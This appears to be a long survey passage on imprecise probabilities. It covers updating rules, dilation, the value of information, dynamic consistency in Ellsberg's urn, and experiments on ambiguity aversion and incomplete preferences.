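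Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sarah Moss appeals to the agent's state of mind instead of a new decision rule. A person in a moral dilemma can act while identifying with one of two conflicting values, even though neither outweighs the other. Moss suggests that an agent with a credal set can likewise identify with one of its probability functions, even though the set doesn't determine which one.

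An agent that identifies with the same function during both offers will take at least one bet. If it identifies with 0.7 during the first offer and 0.3 during the second, it will refuse both. Moss's account therefore lets an agent with imprecise beliefs avoid the loss, but only if it does not change its mind between the bets. While it identifies with one function, it bets exactly as an agent with that single probability would.

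## Learning: updating, dilation and changes of plan

The agent that faced Elga's two bets learned nothing between the offers. In most series of choices, the agent does learn something, as when a doctor sees test results before choosing the next treatment. An agent with a credal set then needs a rule for revising the whole set, and that rule affects how much the agent can learn and whether it will still want to carry out its plans.

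### Updating every probability in the set

The standard rule applies Bayes' rule to each probability function separately. On learning that an event *E* has happened, the agent replaces its credal set *M* with

{ *p*(· | *E*) : *p* in *M* and *p*(*E*) > 0 }.

An agent who learns *E* updates each probability function in the set separately and discards only those that gave *E* probability zero.

Suppose a test result is 100 times as probable if a hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 100:

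| Probability before | After one such result | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

After one result, a range of prior probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99 moves to about 0.50 to 0.9999. A vacuous range, from 0 to 1, never narrows, because priors of 0 and 1 do not change and every value between them is the posterior of some other prior. For the second reason, the range doesn't narrow even if 0 and 1 are excluded.

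Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was not troubled by it. He thought vacuous models suited complete ignorance but were of little practical use, and that nearly vacuous ones could lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that a vacuous range is never a legitimate state of belief. On either view, the agent has to choose a limit. Changing the lower limit from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the bottom of the range after one result from 0.50 to 0.09, and an agent that knows nothing about the hypothesis has no evidence for preferring either limit.

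The range of an agent's probabilities also does not determine how fast the agent learns. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose probability of heads on the next toss of a coin runs from 0.01 to 0.99. Its most extreme priors behave as if it had already seen 99 heads and one tail, or the reverse. After eight heads in nine tosses, its range is still about 0.08 to 0.98. If the most extreme members of a set stay at 0.1 and 0.9 whatever happens, its range never changes, just as a vacuous set's never does.

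### Dropping priors that predicted badly

Another response is to change the rule. Marco Cattaneo and Seamus Bradley have explored a rule known as Alpha Cut, which discards priors that predicted the evidence much worse than others did. The agent fixes a number α between 0 and 1 and keeps a prior only if

*p*(*E*) ≥ α · (the highest probability that any prior in the set gave *E*).

It then applies Bayes' rule to the priors that remain. With α = 0.75 and the test result above, an agent that starts in complete ignorance, with a vacuous range, keeps only the priors of about 0.75 or more, and its range narrows to between 0.997 and 1.

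Peden and colleagues accept this advantage but find that the rule creates new problems. With α = 0.75, a single head makes the agent discard a prior that gave heads a probability of 0.7, even though that prior correctly made heads more likely than tails. An agent that starts with a vacuous set puts the probability of heads at 0.75 or more after that one head, which is a strong opinion to base on so little evidence.

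The same agent may then stop learning. In their model, the lowest probability of heads after a cut is 0.75 times the highest, so if the coin keeps landing heads, the range is still 0.75 to 1 after 200 tosses. The range stays this wide because the formula compares forecasts for a single toss. Any of their priors that gives a run of 200 heads a probability of at least 0.75 must give the next head a probability above 0.998, so an agent that judged priors by the whole run would keep learning.

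A more serious fault is that the agent can lose money for certain. After three heads and one tail, it applies the cut once when considering a bet on heads and again when considering a bet on tails. Its range is then 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. If it is offered a ticket on each for 0.60, it buys both for 1.20, but together they always pay exactly 1. This could not happen if its buying prices came from a single credal set, because such prices are always coherent.

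Peden and colleagues also simulated agents that bet on coins of unknown bias, in tests of 1,000 rounds each. Alpha Cut did no better than the standard rule. Both did as well as an agent with a single uniform prior over the coin's bias when the coin was fair or moderately biased, but worse when it was heavily biased. The simulations used only one value of α and one decision rule, but they provide no evidence that faster updating makes up for the loss of coherence.

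### Dilation

Under the standard rule, an agent's range can also widen. Let *H* be the proposition that a fair coin has landed heads, and let *X* be a proposition unrelated to the toss, about which the agent knows nothing. Someone who knows whether *H* and *X* are true tells the agent whether "heads if and only if *X*" is true. In a version by the philosopher Roger White, this person writes whichever of *X* and "not *X*" is true on the heads side of the coin and the other on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. The agent then sees which proposition lands face up.

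Take a probability function in the agent's set that gives *X* the probability *x*:

| | *X* is true | *X* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | *x*/2 | (1 − *x*)/2 |
| Tails | *x*/2 | (1 − *x*)/2 |

"Heads if and only if *X*" is true in the top left and bottom right cells, whose probabilities add up to 1/2. The probability of heads becomes (*x*/2)/(1/2) = *x* if the agent learns that this statement is true, and 1 − *x* if the agent learns that it is false. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the full range from 0 to 1, which is called dilation.

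White objected in 2010 that the news seems irrelevant to the coin, since the agent has no idea whether *X* is true. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle also requires people's current opinions to match the opinions they expect to have later. The agent knows beforehand that its range for heads will be wide, so it should apparently adopt that range now. But Eva and Stern point out in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that it would then be ignoring its knowledge that the coin is fair. Deferring to known chances therefore conflicts with deferring to one's better-informed future self, which never happens for an agent with one probability function.

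The objection that the news is irrelevant is the easier one to answer. The news leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 only if *x* is exactly 1/2. Someone who is nearly sure of *X* and hears that the coin matches it should become nearly sure of heads. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, stress that one event cannot dilate another if the agent knows the two are independent. In White's case, heads is independent of *X* but not generally independent of the news. Examples that treat the news as irrelevant blur this distinction.

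Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* gives a variant that makes dilation look almost inevitable. An event *G* has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and a fair coin "matches" *G* if it lands heads and *G* happens, or it lands tails and *G* does not. Before the toss, the probability of a match is exactly 1/2. Once the coin has landed heads, it matches if and only if *G* happens, so the probability of a match must equal that of *G*, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If the coin lands tails, the range is the same. The exact 1/2 came only from not knowing how the coin would land, so there is no reason to keep it after the toss.

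James Joyce's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also gives, is that the apparent violation of Reflection comes from looking only at the range of probabilities for heads. The two possible answers lead to the same range but to different credal sets. After one answer, every member treats heads and *X* as equivalent, and after the other, as opposites. Each member also satisfies Reflection, because the average of *x* and 1 − *x* is 1/2. This is right, but an agent offered a bet on heads alone will use only its probabilities for heads, and their range has widened.

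Eva and Stern show that dilation also arises outside credal sets, for agents who have no numerical probabilities and only judge that they are at least as confident in one proposition as in another. A few basic norms for such comparisons imply that these agents can be certain to lose an opinion by learning more. Someone who rejects imprecise probabilities because of dilation would therefore also have to give up one of those norms, or insist that people always have an opinion about which of two propositions is more likely.

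### Paying to avoid free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by looking at free information before making a decision. Dilation threatens this result. Suppose an agent can buy a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if White's coin has landed heads. It will hear the news before deciding, so it has four plans to choose from:

| Plan | Expected gain | Range |
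|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever the news | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Buy only if "heads if and only if *X*" is true | ½(*x* − 0.4) | −0.2 to 0.3 |
| Buy only if it is false | ½(0.6 − *x*) | −0.2 to 0.3 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |

Without the news, a maxmin agent buys the ticket, because the ticket's expected gain is 0.1 under every probability in the set. After hearing either answer, the agent's lowest probability for heads is 0 and the ticket's lowest expected gain is −0.4, so the agent refuses it. An agent that foresees this expects to gain 0.1 without the news and nothing with it, so it would pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the news.

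The table has the same structure as Elga's two bets, so Bewley's agent has a similar problem. If its status quo is not to buy, inertia makes it refuse after either answer, although it prefers the plan of buying whatever the answer. As before, it can avoid the loss by choosing a whole plan and carrying it out.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that free information never has negative value for a maxmin agent that commits to a plan in advance. The agent judges each plan beforehand by its lowest expected value and may choose one that ignores the information. Every option it had without the information is therefore still available and worth just as much. In the ticket example, the best plan is to buy the ticket whatever the news is, so the news is worth exactly zero.

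The result can fail if the agent has to act on the signal. In Iskandar's example, one option always pays nothing, and the other pays 1 if a signal matches a hidden fact and loses 1 if it doesn't. The agent knows only that the signal and the fact may always match, never match or anything in between. If it has to take a different option after each of the two signals, its lowest expected value is −½, so the signal is worth −½.

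Iskandar's theorem does not cover the agent that pays to avoid White's news, because that agent decides afresh after updating. Iskandar presents the theorem as a counterpart to Bradley and Steele's finding that, in sequences of choices, free information can harm a maxmin agent who cannot ignore it. Bradley and Steele also argue that Good's result partly holds for credal sets. Teddy Seidenfeld blames maxmin and would give up that decision rule sooner than give up dilation.

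Imprecision can also make information more valuable. Suppose one option pays 1 in the first of two states and loses 1 in the second, the other does the opposite, and the agent knows nothing about which state is actual. Under maxmin, each option is worth −1. Learning the state raises this to 1, a gain of 2, whereas the gain under any single probability function is at most 1. The excess disappears if the agent can choose between the options by tossing a fair coin, which guarantees an expected value of 0 without any information.

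### A change of mind in Ellsberg's urn

Learning can also reverse a preference. In Ellsberg's urn, where 30 of the 90 balls are red, a maxmin agent prefers the bet on blue or yellow, worth 2/3, to the bet on red or yellow, worth 1/3. Now suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the agent only has to plan whether to choose red or blue if it is not. It plans to choose blue.

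If blue has probability *b*, then learning "not yellow" changes the probability of red to

(1/3) / (1/3 + *b*),

which runs from 1/3, when *b* is 2/3, to 1, when *b* is 0. The probability of blue now runs from 0 to 2/3. The lowest value is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent abandons its plan and chooses red. Once yellow is ruled out, the bet on blue has lost its hedge against unknown odds.

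Someone could exploit an agent that does not foresee this. Suppose the agent holds the bet on red or yellow and pays 0.1 to exchange it for the bet on blue or yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent pays another 0.1 to change back and ends up with its original bet, less 0.2. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so the agent has lost the first 0.1 and gained nothing from the exchange.

The unanimity rule leads to no such reversal. Before the news, the bet on blue or yellow is worth *b* − 1/3 more than the bet on red or yellow, which may be positive or negative, so the agent cannot compare them. After "not yellow", the difference becomes

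(*b* − 1/3) / (*b* + 1/3),

which has the same sign as before for every *b*. The agent still cannot compare the two bets. In general, if two plans differ only when *E* happens, learning *E* divides the difference in their expected values by *p*(*E*), which cannot change its sign. Whatever every member of the set agreed on before the news, they agree on afterwards.

Preferences that follow the unanimity rule are therefore dynamically consistent, provided every prior in the set gives the observed event positive probability. Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, prove that updating every prior is the only rule that guarantees dynamic consistency. In their model of a market that reopens as news arrives, dynamic consistency and Bewley's inertia together ensure that no later trade makes the outcome inefficient. Inertia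 is necessary because an agent with consistent preferences could otherwise still switch between plans it cannot compare.

The reversal returns if the agent uses maxmin to complete its preferences. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022) show this in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality* for the two-preference agent in Gilboa and colleagues' model. In their version of the urn, the number of blue balls is between 15 and 45. At first, the bet on blue or yellow is worth 2/3 and the bet on red or yellow 1/2. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the bet on blue is worth 1/3 and the bet on red 2/5. The subjective preference that the agent uses to decide is therefore inconsistent, although its objective preference, which follows the unanimity rule, stays consistent.

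### Ways to avoid the reversal

Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent with preferences like these should carry out its plan. He compared the agent to a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. After the coin picks one child, the other asks for a second toss, arguing that their mother prefers tossing to giving. The mother refuses because that child has already had a fair chance. Likewise, the agent with the urn has already had its chance of winning on yellow, and choosing blue completes the bet it wanted.

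Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993) turns this idea into an updating rule. After *E*, the agent still counts a fixed payoff in the states *E* rules out, and ranks its options as it would have ranked them beforehand with that payoff included. If there was a prize on yellow, blue is worth 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent chooses blue. If there was no prize on yellow, blue is worth 0 and red 1/3, so it chooses red. The agent keeps to its plan in both cases. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses a rule of this kind.

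In a special case of the rule, the fixed payoff is always the best possible outcome. For agents who fit both maxmin and Schmeidler's theory, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that this amounts to updating only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. "Not yellow" is most probable if all 60 uncertain balls are blue, so the agent concludes that blue has a probability of exactly 2/3. It then chooses blue even if there was never a prize on yellow, when its plan was to choose red. The rule has moved the reversal to the other pair of bets:

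| | No prize on yellow | Prize on yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the news | red | blue |
| Update every prior | red | red |
| Update only the likeliest priors | blue | blue |
| Count the original payoff on yellow | red | blue |

Updating only the priors that gave the news the highest probability has an advantage in other cases. Beissner and Zierhut describe an agent who knows that the second of four states has a probability of 1/4, but does not know how another 1/2 is divided between the first and the fourth. On learning that the state is one of the first two, an agent that updates every prior gives the second state a probability between 1/3 and 1, while one that keeps only the prior that made the news most likely gives it exactly 1/3. Beissner and Zierhut prove that only this rule always prevents a certain kind of dilation, and that no rule can guarantee both this and dynamic consistency.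 Their definition does not cover White's coin, where every prior gives the news a probability of 1/2, so the agent has none to discard and its range of probabilities widens as before.

In Marciano Siniscalchi's approach, the agent foresees its own change of mind. An agent that knows it will choose red after learning "not yellow" does not treat choosing blue as an available plan. It values its position at 1/3, the value of the bet on red or yellow, and won't pay to exchange that bet for one it will later trade back. This prevents the exploitation, but the agent would pay up to 1/3 to make its choice binding in advance, or to choose without hearing whether the ball is yellow.

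Another solution is to enlarge the credal set until the conflict disappears. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a maxmin agent that updates every prior is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the possible pieces of news with other members' probabilities conditional on each piece always yields a member of the set.

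The agent's set for the urn is not rectangular. Its members give "not yellow" a probability between 1/3 and 1, and red a probability between 1/3 and 1 given "not yellow". If every combination has to be in the set, the probability of red runs from

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1 × 1 = 1.

The lower figure describes an urn with 10 red balls, 20 blue and 60 yellow, and the upper one an urn with 90 red balls. The agent knows that its urn is neither of these. With the larger set, the bet on blue or yellow is worth 0 and the bet on red or yellow is still worth 1/3, so the agent plans to choose red and does not change its mind. But it will now pay only 1/9 for a ticket on red, though it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. It also no longer makes both of the common choices in Ellsberg's problem, which the theory was meant to explain.

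Bastianello and colleagues recommend such an enlargement to a government that takes advice from a panel of experts. In effect, the enlargement adds experts who combine one member's forecast of the news with other members' reactions to it. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, likewise allow an agent to use probabilities that its information rules out, and see this as a sophisticated way to avoid foreseeable conflicts. But the enlargement is hard to defend as a description of belief. For White's coin, it would replace the known 1/2 for heads with a range of 0 to 1 before the agent hears anything. This would satisfy Reflection, but Eva and Stern say few epistemologists would accept such a change in order to do so.

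The enlarged set also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball is blue instead, it would need a different set for the same urn. Riedel and colleagues cite a result by Epstein and Michel Le Breton that an agent who is dynamically consistent whatever news might come cannot be sensitive to ambiguity. Rectangularity is therefore most plausible when the agent knows the order in which information will arrive and enlarging the set would not override anything the agent firmly knows.

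### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that these difficulties discredit the attempt to treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. An agent that makes those choices must change its plans in ways that others can exploit, turn down free information, or let its decision depend on something that no longer matters. The last resembles the mistake of honouring sunk costs. Suppose two people know that the ball is not yellow, and each can now bet on red or blue. Only the first would have won a prize if it had been yellow. If they follow Machina, the first bets on blue and the second on red, although they have the same evidence about the urn and can make the same bets.

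Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of their view, people who offer bets in everyday life may have influenced the odds, so it is sensible to be wary when the odds are unknown. Applying this wariness to an urn that nobody has rigged is a mistake, and a theory of rational choice need not accommodate it.

Siniscalchi replied in the same year that refusing information can reflect a reasonable trade-off. If the agent could first place an irrevocable bet on blue or yellow, it would not mind hearing whether the ball was yellow. It objects only to hearing the news before it decides, because its preferences will have changed by the time it chooses. People on a diet make a similar trade-off when they avoid walking past a bakery.

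The comparison is only partly reassuring. A dieter usually regards the later wish for cake as a lapse and sides with the earlier plan. The agent with the urn has made no mistake at either time by its own standards, so it has no such reason to favour its earlier preference. Machina would say that the earlier preference should prevail because the agent formed it by considering the whole bet. This is consistent, but it requires the agent to accept that a prize it can no longer win may still affect what it should do.

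Bewley's agent is less exposed to this criticism because it has no preference between red and blue before or after learning "not yellow". It can therefore follow its earlier plan in choosing between them without acting against any preference. White's coin is a harder case for it, because once it has heard the news, it has no preference for buying the ticket on heads, and only a plan made beforehand gives it a reason to buy.

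## What experiments show about people's choices

Someone who turns down a bet with unknown odds may dislike the bet or may be unable to judge it. Maxmin and Schmeidler's theory with a convex capacity both predict a steady preference for known odds. Bewley's theory predicts that people keep what they have and that their buying prices are lower than their selling prices. It predicts no fixed choice in Ellsberg's problem, so Bewley says Ellsberg's results neither confirm nor contradict it. Walley's theory is even harder to test, because it allows an agent to trade or refuse at any price between the agent's buying and selling prices.

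### Bewley's proposed tests

A maxmin agent also has a gap between its buying and selling prices for an ordinary bet, so Bewley looked at insurance for someone who would suffer the loss. Suppose a worker thinks the probability of losing their job is between 0.1 and 0.3, and losing it would lower their utility by 1. With Bewley's preferences, they buy full insurance only at a price below 0.1, because the probability of loss may be as low as 0.1. With maxmin preferences, they pay up to 0.3, because their expected utility without insurance is −0.3 in the worst case. Someone with the same beliefs but nothing to lose sells the policy for about 0.3 or more under either theory, so only Bewley's theory leaves a gap between the buying and selling prices.

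Bewley cites experiments that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth reported in 1985, which tended to find such gaps when the probability of the loss was vague, but he notes that game theory and private information could also explain the gaps.

Bewley also proposed showing people a stranger's photograph and offering them a series of bets on the stranger's age. Each bet they accepted would become their new status quo, which they could keep or exchange when the next offer came. If people change a rough plan only for an improvement, there should be a credal set under which each accepted bet is better than the one before. But the stricter version of inertia applies only to surprises, and these people would expect more offers. Bewley thought that they would then behave largely as maxmin predicts, so that only irregular choices would support his theory.

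An experimenter could instead find people whose starting positions already differ, for example by trading small insurance contracts with workers who might lose their jobs and with people who have nothing at stake. Bewley expected any such experiment to be "fraught with ambiguities". For instance, the workers may know more about their own jobs than the others do.

### How common are Ellsberg's choices?

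Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had students choose between an urn of unknown composition and each of 21 urns with known odds, for a prize of 15 euros. Of those who picked an urn, most took the known one when it gave at least a 50% chance of winning, and the unknown one when the known chance was 40% or less. At 45%, neither urn had a clear majority. The students therefore disliked unknown odds only mildly, whereas a maxmin agent who considered every composition possible would prefer even a 5% known chance to the unknown urn.

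Other experiments have found less ambiguity aversion than Ellsberg's informal survey suggested. In 2012, Ken Binmore and colleagues varied the known chance of drawing red until people were indifferent between betting on red and betting on the unknown colours. Treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted people's answers better than any theory of ambiguity aversion the researchers tested. In a 2016 follow-up by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues, people who chose consistently were much more likely to be neutral towards ambiguity than people who did not.

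However, most experimenters pay participants for one decision picked at random, which may hide some ambiguity aversion because it can act as a hedge, like Raiffa's coin toss. Someone who bets on blue in one decision and on yellow in another has a known overall chance of winning. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which this method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion.

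### Portfolios with unknown odds

Dembo and colleagues test whole theories instead of choices between single pairs of bets. They use data that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In that experiment, 154 people each divided a budget among three securities 50 times, at changing prices. Each security paid out in a different one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, like the colours in Ellsberg's urn. A person could avoid the unknown odds by buying equal amounts of the two securities that depended on them.

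A score between 0 and 1 measures how closely a person's choices fit a theory. Suppose someone buys portfolio A when they could have bought B for less, and B when they could have bought A for less. No complete preference that favors more money over less fits both choices. If the cheaper portfolio cost only 2% less each time, cutting both budgets by slightly more than 2% would make that portfolio unaffordable and remove the conflict. The score is the largest number by which all the budgets can be multiplied so that the choices fit the theory, here 0.98.

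| Theory | What it requires | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | probability 1/3 for each state and one utility function | 28.6% |
| "Kinked" utility | a fixed extra weight on the lower or higher of the two uncertain payoffs | 39.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | the three states treated alike, but not necessarily expected utility | 44.8% |
| The better of the last two for each person | | 50.0% |
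| The whole multiple-prior class | the two uncertain states treated alike, and the known odds respected | 68.2% |

Kinked utility has the form

*U* = ⅔ · α · *u*(lower uncertain payoff) + ⅓ · *u*(payoff with known odds) + ⅔ · (1 − α) · *u*(higher uncertain payoff).

When α is ½, this is expected utility, and a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. In this experiment, maxmin and Schmeidler's theory with a convex capacity both take this form. The best-fitting α is below 0.65 for nearly everyone, and the median is slightly above ½. An α of 0.6 corresponds to a maxmin agent whose probability for each uncertain state ranges from about 0.27 to 0.40, a much narrower range than the 0 to 2/3 that the evidence allows.

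People differ widely around these averages. One person bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain securities at almost any price, and those choices scored 0.66 for expected utility, 0.85 for kinked utility and 0.93 for the multiple-prior class. Kinked utility fits 66 people better than probabilistic sophistication does and 69 people worse, and the two tie for 19.

Scores can never fall when a theory becomes less demanding, so some of the improvement from 28.6% to 68.2% would occur even if nobody cared about ambiguity. To check whether this explained the whole improvement, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who treat all three states alike but make random errors. Allowing multiple priors raised real people's scores more than simulated people's, so the real people's departures from a single prior were not just random errors.

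In a matching experiment, 168 people faced the same task but knew that each state had a probability of 1/3. Their scores for expected utility had a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the first group's, so unknown odds did not make expected utility fit detectably worse. They did, however, give theories with several priors more scope to improve on it. One could measure how much of that potential improvement comes from ambiguity by also calculating the multiple-prior score for the second group, treating two of the three states as if their probabilities were unknown.

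*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment and a panel survey in which most people's choices failed exact tests of both expected utility and maxmin.

In Dembo and colleagues' data, 134 of the 154 people contradicted themselves directly at least once, by choosing A over B and B over A as in the example above. Only 25 had any longer cycles that did not contain such a pair. Dembo and colleagues attribute the direct contradictions to incomplete preferences, but careless choices would produce them too. Direct contradictions were also about as common when all the odds were known, with a median of four per person in both experiments, so unsettled beliefs about the odds are unlikely to be the main cause.

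### Letting people avoid a choice

A direct test for incomplete preferences has to give people a way to show that they cannot rank two options. In a 2006 experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, people postponed choices between lotteries and sure payments even when waiting cost them a little. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, compared forced choices among riskless options with free choices, which people could decline to make, and let people select several options. Someone who is indifferent can then select all the options they like equally instead of declining to choose. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that people may also defer a choice to keep their options open, or because their preferences change.

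People's answers also vary with how they are asked, which suggests that they lack a settled preference. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment in which 48% of 104 people chose one option over another. Another 170 people instead stated what value would make the two options equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the option that the 48% chose. This could mean that people had no preference until someone asked, or that each method made them weigh the options' features differently.

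#### Choosing the coin toss

Cettolin and Riedl had participants choose repeatedly between an urn with a known chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. Participants could also choose "I am indifferent between the two urns", which let a fair random device decide. The known chance changed by five percentage points from one choice to the next, so someone who assigns the unknown urn a single value can be indifferent at most once. But after excluding those who had made clearly inferior choices, 48% of the remaining 35 participants used the device at least twice.

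Cettolin and Riedl checked two other explanations. If participants had been careless or unable to notice small differences, they should also have used the device repeatedly when choosing between a known urn and a certain 7.50 euros. Only 10% of a second group did so. The other explanation is that participants treated different known chances as nearly equal. Cettolin and Riedl estimated this tendency from separate lottery choices, and it was strong enough to explain the result for only 3 of the 17 repeated users.

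In another experiment, the researchers raised the prize for the unknown urn to 20 euros. Suppose someone's probability of winning with the unknown urn runs from 33% to 47% and their utility is proportional to money. When the prizes are equal, they cannot rank the unknown urn against known chances of 35%, 40% and 45%. With the higher prize, the known chances they cannot rank it against lie between 45% and 60%. As this predicts, participants used the device significantly more often at known chances of 55% and 60%.

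A complete preference for the coin toss itself could also explain these results. Someone may like to mix known and unknown odds as a hedge, which maxmin excludes but some broader theories of ambiguity aversion allow. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore added an experiment in which, as Karni and Vierø describe it, participants who had repeatedly chosen the toss had to pay to keep it. Someone who strictly prefers the toss should be willing to pay a small enough fee, whereas someone who only used it to avoid a comparison has no reason to pay.

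About half of the participants used the device repeatedly. Of these, half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest behaved in ways that fitted both explanations. The clearest evidence of incompleteness therefore comes from roughly a quarter of all participants.

Agranov and Ortoleva also found that many people randomise over wide ranges of options, even when the odds are known. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney compares three explanations for this randomising and finds that random variation in people's choices explains most of it, while incomplete preferences and a taste for hedging each explain a small part.

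#### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 501 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank one gamble higher, rank the two equally or say they did not know how to rank them. An algorithm used their rankings to choose a different gamble, which determined their payment, and ignored the comparisons they could not make. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that someone could in principle manipulate this method, but they found no sign that anyone had.

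Overall, 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only 2 to 3% of comparisons. They seemed to distinguish this answer from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, more than 90% ranked them equally. They said "I don't know" more often when the two gambles were very different, and these answers took them the longest.

Another group of 200 people compared gambles with hidden payoffs. When both gambles paid 14 dollars in one case and the same hidden sum in the other, 93% ranked them equally. When the hidden sums differed, 36% did not know how to rank them.

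Unsettled beliefs explain little of this incompleteness. Of those who were certain of the probability that the word would be a verb, 36% still said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 42% of the others. Giving people the exact odds made almost no difference. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from tastes, especially attitudes to risk.

This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's finding that the random device was popular only when the odds were unknown. The tasks may explain part of the difference. The urns in Cettolin and Riedl's main experiment offered the same two prizes, so attitudes to risk did not matter. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles had different payoffs, so people also had to decide how much risk was worth taking. But attitudes to risk also mattered when Cettolin and Riedl had people choose between lotteries and a sure payment, and very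 few people used the device repeatedly in that task. The evidence is therefore mixed on which source of incompleteness matters more.

Nielsen and Rigotti also asked the same people to make the comparisons again without the options of indifference or "I don't know". Between the two versions, 94% of them reversed at least one strict preference. If these reversals count as incompleteness, it affects 16% of comparisons rather than 2 or 3%. Other people often said "I don't know" about the same pairs, which supports this reading, but people may also make more mistakes on hard comparisons.

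#### Betting on shapes

Halevy and colleagues designed a test in which every bet offered the same prize, 30 Canadian dollars, so tastes could not matter. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students saw two shapes and could bet on which had the larger area. For each bet, they stated the known chance of winning the prize that they considered equally good. They could give a single number, or a range within which a coin toss would decide between the bet and the known chance. They could also choose one of the two bets or mix them in any proportion.

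The answers distinguish the main theories. For maxmin and Bewley's theory, suppose that the probability that the left shape is larger runs from 0.4 to 0.6:

| Theory | Answer for left | Answer for right | Sum of the upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a probability of 0.6 for left | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Maxmin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bewley's theory, with a coin toss in place of inertia | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 |

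More general multiple-prior theories with complete preferences allow ranges, but the upper limits cannot add up to more than 1. In these theories, people choose the coin toss only because they value hedging, which also makes them cautious about each bet on its own.

Expected utility fitted 53% of all rounds. Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and the upper limits in those rounds added up to 1.26 on average. About 90% of the rounds with a range contradicted the multiple-prior theories, and 43% contradicted even a much broader class of complete preferences that value hedging. Maxmin's distinctive pattern, two single numbers that add up to less than 1, appeared in only 0.5% of all rounds.

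Students mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of this mixing to indifference, because the students gave exactly 0.5 for both bets. Complete preferences that value hedging can explain another 38%. Neither can explain the remaining 30%, which Halevy and colleagues take as evidence of incompleteness. They identify incompleteness by elimination, so some of these cases could be errors. But students who did well on a comprehension quiz gave similar answers, and choices that contradicted the theories took longer than choices that fitted them.

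One comparison in an experiment by Halevy and colleagues separates indifference from incomparability especially well. Students saw two squares in one round and two rectangles, with nearly the same areas as the squares, in another. They identified the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they gave 0.5 for both bets in half of the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave a range more often for the rectangles. Comparing the rectangles required weighing differences in both height and width, while students could compare the squares by a single length.

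Halevy and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test Bewley's theory. Their version of the theory also leaves out inertia, the assumption that people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative, because neither bet was the status quo. The results therefore support Bewley's account of when people cannot compare two bets, but they do not test his account of what people choose in that case.

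### Habit, error and rationality

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices by arguing that people apply a wariness learned from rigged bets to urns that nobody has rigged. This is partly a claim about psychology. Cettolin and Riedl guarded against real suspicion by letting participants pick their own winning colour and having an uninvolved colleague fill the urn. Participants still tended to prefer the known odds. This suggests that they were not worried about cheating, but it does not refute Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation, because a habit can persist where it serves no purpose. A better test would be to see whether the preference fades once people have experience with fair urns or have heard the argument against it.

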